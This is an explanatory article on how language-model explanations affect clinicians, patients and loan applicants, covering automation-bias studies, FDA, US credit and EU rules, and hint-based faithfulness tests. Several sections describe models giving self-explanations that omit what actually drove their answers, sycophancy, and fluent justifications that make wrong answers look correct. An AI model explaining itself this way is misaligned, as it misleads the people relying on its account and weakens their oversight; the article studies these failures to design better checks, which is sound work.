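# Language-model explanations for clinicians, patients and other non-experts in high-stakes decisions

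## What a language-model explanation is and why it can mislead

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. One of its uses is to explain the output of computer systems to people who cannot inspect them, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool, a patient reading a test result, or a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down. Most of the controlled experiments on how such readers respond come from medicine. They concern clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician or a patient a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular case.

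Research on explaining such software predates today's language models and began with a different problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes the earlier systems as reliable at one narrow task but opaque to their users, so designers added explanations to win trust. Language models pose nearly the opposite problem. They write in the user's own language and readily give a reason for any answer, but neither the answer nor the reason is guaranteed to be correct.

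In an invented case, a 41-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sharp chest pain when he breathes in. The doctor enters her findings into a decision-support tool, which names pneumonia and adds this explanation: "He has a mild fever and a raised white cell count, both common in bacterial infection. The X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the right lung. Pain on breathing in fits an infection that has reached the lining of the lung." These statements are true of the patient and of pneumonia, but the man has a blood clot in the lung, which can produce the same four findings. The explanation also leaves out a swollen calf recorded in his notes.

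The doctor has learned only that the findings are compatible with pneumonia, which she already knew. She cannot tell from the text whether the software took the calf into account. She also has no sign that the tool is wrong in this case, since the three sentences would have read just as smoothly if the diagnosis were correct. If she was unsure about the diagnosis, the explanation has probably made her more confident in it.

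### Three kinds of text that look alike

*Explainability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), repeats a list of four ways to explain a single output: score how much each input influenced it, ask the model for an explanation in words, have the model reason in steps, or tie the answer to retrieved documents. All four can appear on screen as the same short paragraph. The reader needs to know where the sentences came from, and there are three main possibilities.

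A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. The model may write it afterwards, or it may be the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Users of commercial products often see neither in its original form. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. If the doctor's three sentences are a self-explanation, they come only from the model, and she can check them against the patient's case but not against the process that produced the diagnosis.

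Some explanations are calculated as numbers and then put into words. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it moved the model's prediction. One common method, LIME, gets these scores by fitting a simple model that approximates how the complicated one behaves around the case in question. The scores might show that the white cell count did most to raise the estimate of pneumonia and that the calf did almost nothing. A language model would then turn them into a sentence, which someone could check against the scores. The scores also need some caution. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that they are approximations calculated after the prediction, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

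The three sentences might also be the language model's summary, with references, of guidelines or studies that the software retrieved. A reader can open a cited guideline and check whether the passage supports the summary. But even a perfect summary of the guidance on pneumonia would not show why the software settled on that diagnosis or whether this man has the disease.

A product can mix all of this in one paragraph. A sentence with a sound reference then makes the sentence next to it seem more credible, even though that sentence may be a hallucination (convincing but false content from a language model).

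### Plausible, faithful and actionable

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) separates three qualities an explanation can have. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's answer. Actionability is how far it helps the reader decide and act well. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. In the case of the man with the clot, a faithful explanation might have read, "The swollen calf did not affect this estimate." The diagnosis would still have been wrong, but the doctor would have had a fair chance of catching the error.

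They argue that self-explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. Their opinion paper relies on other people's studies and contains no experiment or working system of its own, so its recommendations still need testing.

The claim about plausibility has the firmest support. Developers optimise language models to produce coherent and helpful text, and the models also tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with the person they are addressing. To measure how such text affects belief, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions. On average, ratings rose when a model-written argument for the answer accompanied it and fell when the argument was against it. The arguments had this effect even though ordinary adults count as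 experts on common sense. The 13,600 ratings collected from language models shifted in a similar way, which makes a second model a doubtful judge of whether an explanation deserves belief.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add that researchers often measure plausibility badly. Ratings depend on who gives them, because technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning or an invented fact. Some researchers also score an explanation by how closely it matches one human explanation, even though two competent people may explain the same decision differently.

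The paper gives three reasons to doubt that these explanations are faithful. A language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer and has no separate access to a record of that process, so the explanation is probably not a report of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained. And when sycophancy, bias or hallucination has shaped an answer, the model may still write a coherent justification that mentions none of them. "Questionably" is the right word because the paper also argues that the usual tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that fail for language models, so those tests cannot prove unfaithfulness any better than faithfulness.

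An explanation is worst when it has high plausibility but low faithfulness. The paper borrows the term "adversarial helpfulness" for one result, explanations that make an incorrect answer look correct.

#### Why an unfaithful explanation is unsafe to act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point, and a loan refusal illustrates it. Suppose a bank's software refuses an applicant, and the accompanying text gives her short employment history as the reason. She waits a year and applies again. If the software actually refused her because of her existing debts, she has lost the year, and being more careful would not have helped. A doctor has a similar problem when she checks the reasons on the screen, finds them true and accepts the diagnosis, because those facts may have had little to do with how the software reached it.

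A faithful explanation, one that accurately tracks the model's decision, may still be too technical, too opaque or too remote from the reader's task to help them decide. A complete table of attribution scores for two hundred laboratory values would be of little use to a patient choosing between two treatments or to a doctor with only ten minutes. The paper notes that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training.

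#### The communicative interface

The paper proposes treating the model's prose as a communicative interface, a readable layer over evidence that somebody can check, rather than as evidence itself. A separate calculation supplies the faithful part, and the language model translates it into prose, adjusting vocabulary and detail to the reader. In doing so, the model may overinterpret the scores, omit some of them or invent a causal claim. The paper warns that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful text may mislead more than no explanation at all. It therefore calls for narrow instructions to the model, a fixed output structure and a step that verifies the text.

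The paper also recommends a second use of self-explanations, as arguments for readers to weigh rather than faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A medical system would set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet the paper also says that an explanation's benefits depend on its faithfulness. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on the reader. An argument can be sound even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer, and a doctor can check the case for pneumonia against the patient's condition and her own training. A patient usually cannot do this, and neither can a loan applicant, who has no independent view of how the bank's software treats her debts. These readers need explanations based on something that someone else has checked.

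### Deference without written reasons

Readers of a fluent explanation already tend to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. This tendency, called automation bias, appears even in experiments where the machine gives no reasons in words. The best-known medical example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), did not involve a language model.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. A system that the researchers presented as AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but it was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion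 was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which in practice could lead to needless further tests.

The advice was simulated. Pictures in the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show that the interface could display a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image, so the readers had some visual explanation but no written one. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readers' answers had no consequences. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged they had not compared these results with those of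 radiologists working without the system. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is therefore a difference between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, and nobody knows how many of the 12 the same readers would have misjudged alone. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it does not estimate how much harm this would cause in an ordinary screening clinic.

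A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without, and some marks pointed to aneurysms that were not there. On those scans, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This last result is more reassuring than the one from mammography, though it rests on few readings.

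People defer to human advice in this way too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. The review also covers a trial of language-model advice in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The training therefore did not make physicians immune to the errors, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show how much the training helped.

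Some explanations do seem to reduce the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the AI's advice came first and was wrong, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and in 17.8% with them. Six radiologists is a very small sample, and they saw the heat maps in the last of three sessions with the same images, so practice may explain part of the drop.

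Still, the result fits Sánchez's suggestion, presented as an untested hypothesis, that AI support helps most where checking it takes little effort. A radiologist can check a coloured region by looking at the image under it, but checking whether the three sentences about pneumonia justify the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis.

### Trust, reliance and why more trust is not a success

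Trust is the reader's belief that a system is reliable, while reliance is whether the reader follows its advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI (2022)* argues for distinguishing the two because an attitude makes a behaviour more likely without determining it. A doctor may rate a tool highly in a questionnaire but often overrule it, or distrust it but follow it when short of time.

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making (2024)* counts reliance on advice as adequate when a person accepts a correct suggestion or rejects an incorrect one. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A related term, calibration, is the match between confidence, stated or felt, and accuracy. A reader with well-calibrated trust is confident in the tool about as often as the tool is right.

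Agreement alone is weak evidence of any of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* observes that a record of accepted advice does not show whether the person followed the system or reached the same view independently. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, the researchers counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, although some residents might have made the same mistake unaided.

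Relying too little on a model is also harmful, so lowering trust in general would not fix the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of the physicians with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. One possible reason the researchers give is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers did not test this.

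Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what a measure of trust can hide. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, hard enough that few could solve them unaided. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and exactly half of these answers were correct. Participants judged whether the answers were right and earned a bonus for judging well.

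| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted when the answer was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation, written afterwards, arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With the one-sided explanation, participants accepted 66.0% of all answers, against 57.3% with no explanation. A designer who measured only acceptance would report an improvement, although participants were slightly worse at catching errors. The paper concludes that such explanations and chains of thought raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but its figures only partly support this. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the rise in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 58.0%, is about four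 judgements, and the chain of thought produced no rise. The safer reading is that both kinds of text made people accept more right answers and did not help them reject wrong ones.

How much that matters depends on how often the tool errs. If the tool is right 19 times in 20, the same one-sided explanation would increase the number of correct decisions. But it would not help the human reader catch the remaining errors, which is what the reader was there to do.

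Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. This was the highest rate for any explanation, even though a different model had written it after the answer was given. The rate was 56.5% for the chain of thought from the model that had actually answered. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the accompanying answers, and their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time.

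## Deciding what the explanation must let its reader do

Readers can like an explanation that doesn't help them catch errors, so designers should focus on what readers can do after reading it rather than on whether they approve of it. Designers should decide what that is before generating any text, because a fluent paragraph is easy to approve once it exists.

### Writing the requirement first

A requirement must be based on who will read the explanation, what they must decide, what they can check for themselves, how long they have, and the consequences of a mistake. It should be a sentence that a tester could later find to be true or false. For the emergency doctor whose patient had a blood clot, it might be: "Within one minute, the doctor can see which recorded findings the software used and which it ignored." The paragraph about pneumonia would fail because it didn't show whether the software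 had taken the swollen calf into account. "The explanation is clear and helpful" would be useless as a requirement because the same paragraph would pass.

The table applies the questions to four invented readers.

| Reader | What they must decide | What they can check | Time | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung specialist, with a suggested treatment for a rare disease | Whether to start the treatment | Scans, test results, the studies behind the advice | Perhaps half an hour | Months on the wrong drug |
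| General practitioner or nurse, with advice that a cough needs no referral | Whether to refer the patient | History, examination, a short guideline | Part of a ten-minute appointment | A late cancer diagnosis |
| Patient at home, with an automated comment on a blood test | Whether to call the doctor, and how soon | Own symptoms, medicines and personal details | As long as they like, but with nobody to ask | Late treatment or needless fear |
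| Person whose application for credit or a benefit has failed | Whether to correct the data, object or apply again | Own income, debts and household | Until the deadline for an objection | Months without money they should have had |

The specialist can judge a medical argument on its merits and needs no introduction to the disease. The explanation should quickly show her evidence she can inspect, including how closely the patients in the studies resembled hers and which test results the software lacked.

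A general practitioner can examine the patient but may never have seen the rare condition in question, so he needs to know which findings would overturn the advice. For example, "No referral, provided that she has not lost weight or coughed up blood" gives him two questions to ask before the patient leaves. A nurse may also need to know when to pass the decision to a doctor.

Patients can notice when the software has the wrong list of their medicines, and they can follow a plain instruction about what to do and by when. The requirement for their explanation should not include weighing the medical argument, and it should name the person who checks the medical content before patients receive the text.

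An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, what would have changed it and where to send an objection. A sympathetic paragraph about responsible lending doesn't give her that information.

One recommendation may need several explanations. If a hospital's software advises against an operation, the surgeon has to check the advice and the patient has to understand the choice. If an insurer then refuses to pay because of the same output, the patient may also want to dispute the refusal. A simplified version of the surgeon's explanation would not help the patient do either.

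### What intensive-care staff asked for

The entries in such a table are guesses until somebody asks the readers. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The interviewees saw a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each warning. The factors came from calculated scores, not a language model, so the answers are more useful for deciding what an explanation should contain than how to word it.

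Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. One senior nurse said a patient's length of stay added little, because staff already know that risk rises with it. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. Seven asked for explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or where it might be biased. Three wanted a probable cause, such as a warning of possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) instead of an alert about temperature alone.

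The clinicians wanted more explanation for some decisions than for others. One nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs little explanation, but diagnosing a pneumonia that staff might mistake for chronic lung disease needs more. A senior doctor would trust the tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most to less experienced staff, and less as users get to know a tool. Their evidence is thin. Only two participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing more or less explanation, and none had used AI-driven decision support at work, so they were predicting their future habits. Wrong suggestions also swayed very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, which is a reason to keep explanations for senior staff.

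Twelve participants said they would trust a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and seven wanted explanations that fitted their thinking. This preference may well predict which tools clinicians adopt, but it would be dangerous to require that explanations fit the doctor's thinking. The pneumonia paragraph would have met that requirement perfectly. Four participants saw value in a plausible explanation that could either reinforce or challenge their view. To allow for a challenge, the requirement can be that the doctor is able to see the strongest recorded finding against the recommendation.

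A junior doctor said that tools like this become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because colleagues trust data in black and white over somebody's intuition. A clinician may therefore use an explanation to persuade a colleague who has not examined the patient, and designers could easily overlook this second reader.

### When two methods explain one alert differently

Rahman and colleagues tested whether contradictions between attribution methods trouble clinicians by showing participants two patients, each with one alert and two lists of factors. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alert, but the other method's list omitted that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

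Most participants were not worried. They would examine the patient anyway, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. A senior doctor said that separate pieces of evidence often support one conclusion. But the same doctor said that information out of context could leave a clinician less certain, and two others also raised the risk of confusion.

Every alert in the exercise was correct. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians would dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation, and the answers are reassuring on that point. However, the participants' tolerance depended on the alert being accurate, which nobody on a ward knows at the time. When an alert is false, a conflict between two explanations might be the only sign on the screen that something is wrong, and the interviews cannot show whether staff would notice it.

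It is also unclear which list was the better explanation. A factor that matches the vital sign behind the alarm is consistent with the patient's condition, but the model may have relied on something else. If it did, the odd-looking list was more faithful to the model.

A language model would make the difference between the two lists harder to see, because it could turn either one into a smooth paragraph that reads as the only possible account. The designer should therefore choose a method beforehand, for a stated reason, and compare it with at least one other on real cases. If both lists would lead the nurse to examine the same thing, she can safely ignore the difference. If one points to breathing and the other to blood pressure, the screen should show both or prompt a review of the patient without naming a cause.

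A lender can tolerate less disagreement between explanation methods than a clinician can. If one method attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debts and another to her short employment history, the two resulting letters would lead her to do different things. She also can't check the explanation herself, as a clinician could by examining the patient.

### The American test of independent review

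In the United States, the explanation can affect whether medical software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, and so out of device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
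2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

Software that fails a condition is not illegal. It is a device, and the FDA's device rules apply to it.

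FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of the conditions. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. To support independent review, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The maker should also identify the inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data used and the results. The output for each patient should include relevant details of the case and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value. The most useful information should come first, to avoid overload. Makers may meet the condition in other ways, as long as a professional can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

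One product in the FDA's examples suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly stated its purpose, users and patients, and the doctor has enough time to think. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record the software considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

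Another product ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs but fails the condition because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient. Adding a fluent summary of the research would not be enough to meet the condition. By contrast, the FDA accepts a product for kidney failure that shows how a patient's details match the criteria in treatment guidelines and flags any missing information.

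The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, however good its explanation, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency cites automation bias, which grows under time pressure and can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act when no advice appears. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event may fall outside device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA's list of devices also includes a product that closely resembles the Australian deterioration tool. That product analyses hourly heart-rate and blood-oxygen readings and alerts staff, and it meets none of the four conditions.

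At a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras slightly softened the rule about time. He said that software predicting the next 24 hours does not necessarily fail, and that use in acute care does not by itself determine whether software passes. Asked about language models, he said that software using one may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. When the moderator asked what kind of usability testing would demonstrate this, Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request such evidence if it had doubts.

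The condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a maker could meet it by supplying every relevant document, even if the doctor never opens one. A maker that wants to know whether reviews happen has to set its own test, such as giving professionals a wrong recommendation and counting how many find the fault using only the material on the screen.

The invented pneumonia tool would have trouble meeting several conditions. It could use a radiologist's written report, but analysing the X-ray itself would be enough to make it a device. It also named a single diagnosis, and the FDA regards a specific diagnostic output as going beyond a recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, for example when it gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable.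 That example does not fit this case, because a blood clot was not highly improbable in a man with chest pain and a swollen calf.

A self-explanation may not be enough for the fourth condition either. The FDA faulted the mammography product for not revealing the variables that influenced its output, and a self-explanation that gives variables that are only plausible seems to have the same defect.

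### Software that advises patients

The exemption covers only software for professionals. When software gives recommendations to patients or their carers, the FDA treats it as a device, even if it explains its recommendations well. One example is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Under other policies, the agency chooses not to regulate some low-risk products, but the statutory test of independent review does not apply to software for patients.

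In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper sets no requirements and that comments are due by 19 October. The FDA proposes to assess risk by where a device falls between informing people and acting by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do.

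According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive. The agency acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise a wrong output and may be harmed by relying on it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has also asked whether outputs for patients are inherently riskier than outputs for professionals.

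A designer does not need to wait for the answers. If a text's safety depends on the patient consulting a doctor, the requirement should state when to do so and what to ask, and someone should confirm that the patient can reach a doctor. The Australian interviews with intensive-care staff don't show what else patients want explained, so the designer will have to ask patients. The staff asked for trends in vital signs because they can examine the person in the bed and change the treatment, which a patient at home cannot do.

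### From checking advice to contesting a decision

A doctor who reads a recommendation can still reject it, and the explanation succeeds if she does so when the advice is wrong.

When an applicant reads a refusal, somebody has already made the decision, and she wants to know whether they used wrong facts, broke a rule or overlooked something. The explanation succeeds if she can find a mistake and knows what to do about it. A persuasive case for refusing her is of no use unless it contains the reasons that actually led to the refusal, so faithfulness matters more here than in the clinic.

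In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to meet internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the lender's software rejected her application because of her debts, a polished letter that blames her employment history would break the rule, but even a clumsy letter that says only "debts too high in relation to income" could satisfy it.

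The rule does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the official interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. She may learn that her length of employment was a problem without learning how many more months would have been enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a copy and dispute errors in it.

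Conflicts between explanation methods reappear here. The official interpretation allows several ways of selecting the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose that she scored 10 points for employment and 12 for debts:

| Comparison group | Average for employment | Her shortfall | Average for debts | Her shortfall | Main reason in the letter |
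|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 18 | 8 | 16 | 4 | Employment |
| All applicants | 12 | 2 | 20 | 8 | Debts |

Both calculations use her real scores and both are permissible, but they would lead to different advice. A language model that writes the letter cannot determine which one to use, so the lender has to choose. It should prefer a comparison that shows the applicant what kept her from being approved.

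### The European right to an explanation

European data-protection law links the explanation more directly to challenging a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it permits such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

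The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile-phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she received was false. It indicated that her credit was very good, but the assessment used by the operator had rated her not creditworthy.

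An expert for the Austrian court proposed that the company disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also proposed a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a general minimum. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its system is, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used.

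The judges also said that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An explanation such as "With €200 less in monthly debt payments, you would have passed" is short, and she can act on it. To know whether it is true, somebody has to run the assessment again with the lower figure. A language model can produce the same sentence without doing any calculation, and the reader would see no difference.

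Such a sentence can also leave out something she might want to contest. The expert's list of personal data included date of birth, address and sex. An applicant who is told only that lower debts would have helped may never learn that her address also counted. The Court's press summary, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), calls for an explanation of which data the company used and how, so the explanation should list the data even if it also gives a single change that would have reversed the result.

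Fluent text therefore meets only part of the European standard. The Court requires an explanation to be concise and easy to understand, but also to describe how the result was reached. The two credit results conflicted, and the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual one.

The customer still has limited ways to check the answer. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A designer therefore needs to keep a record of the calculation behind each letter, since an official may later compare the two.

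A company that only supplies the score may still be responsible. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, cites the Court's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a score is itself an automated decision when another business "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with someone.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

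The GDPR right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But in many hospitals, banks and benefit offices, a person sees the software's output and then decides. The EU's AI Act addresses this situation in its rules for high-risk systems, which include software for judging creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to design the system so that the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and any features that help explain its output. A paragraph about one patient or borrower could be part of this information, but it cannot replace information about how the system performs across many cases.

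Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or override its output. An explanation that makes every recommendation sound equally convincing works against these aims. Finding out whether an explanation helps overseers reject bad outputs requires observing what they do, because the quality of the prose cannot show this.

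Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

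A language model cannot write the explanation that Article 86 requires from the software's output alone. Suppose a benefits officer sees a software warning that a claimant may have undeclared income, telephones the claimant's employer and then refuses the claim. An accurate explanation has to cover the warning, the call and how much weight the officer gave to each. Unless the officer records the call and those weights, the model can only guess at them.

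The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, credit and public benefits. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which is usually classed as high-risk as a regulated medical device instead. A European patient may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation of a refused benefit than of a computer-assisted diagnosis.

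Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the delay to the high-risk duties does not automatically postpone it. But the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, and it is unclear how much a claimant could achieve with it before December 2027.

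## Testing whether a model's own explanation reports what drove its answer

American credit rules and the Court of Justice both require a company to give the reasons that actually produced a decision. The easiest way to get reasons from a language model is to ask it for a self-explanation, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether those reasons caused the decision.

A model generates its explanation by next-word prediction, just as it generates its answer. If an emergency doctor asks her tool why it wrote "pneumonia", it will probably mention fever and white cells, because texts that argue for pneumonia mention them. It would be just as likely to mention them if something else in the notes had led to the answer.

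A chain of thought can partly cause the answer, because the model uses it as input when writing that answer. But the case notes are also input, so a factor in them can affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

Since researchers can't simply read off the cause, they change the input and see what happens to the answer and the explanation.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers add something to the question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for today's models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

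Young's own version of the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

The disclosure rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3.

Suppose a hospital tests a decision-support tool on 200 old cases of chest pain, none of them pneumonia. It runs each case through the tool twice, adding the line "Triage nurse suspects pneumonia" the second time. The counts in this table are invented.

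| Effect of adding the line | Cases | Explanations that mention the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changed to pneumonia | 50 | 15 |
| Diagnosis stayed the same, and was not pneumonia | 120 | 72 |
| Diagnosis was pneumonia both times | 20 | 8 |
| Diagnosis changed to something else | 10 | 5 |
| All cases | 200 | 100 |

The disclosure rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. With only 50 changed cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Most of the mentions come from cases in which the nurse's view made no difference, so dividing all mentions by all cases would overstate the rate at 50%.

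A nurse's suspicion is reasonable evidence, and a doctor may want the tool to consider it. The harm comes from the 35 explanations that leave it out, because a doctor who has already heard the nurse's view would mistake the tool's answer for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the nurse's.

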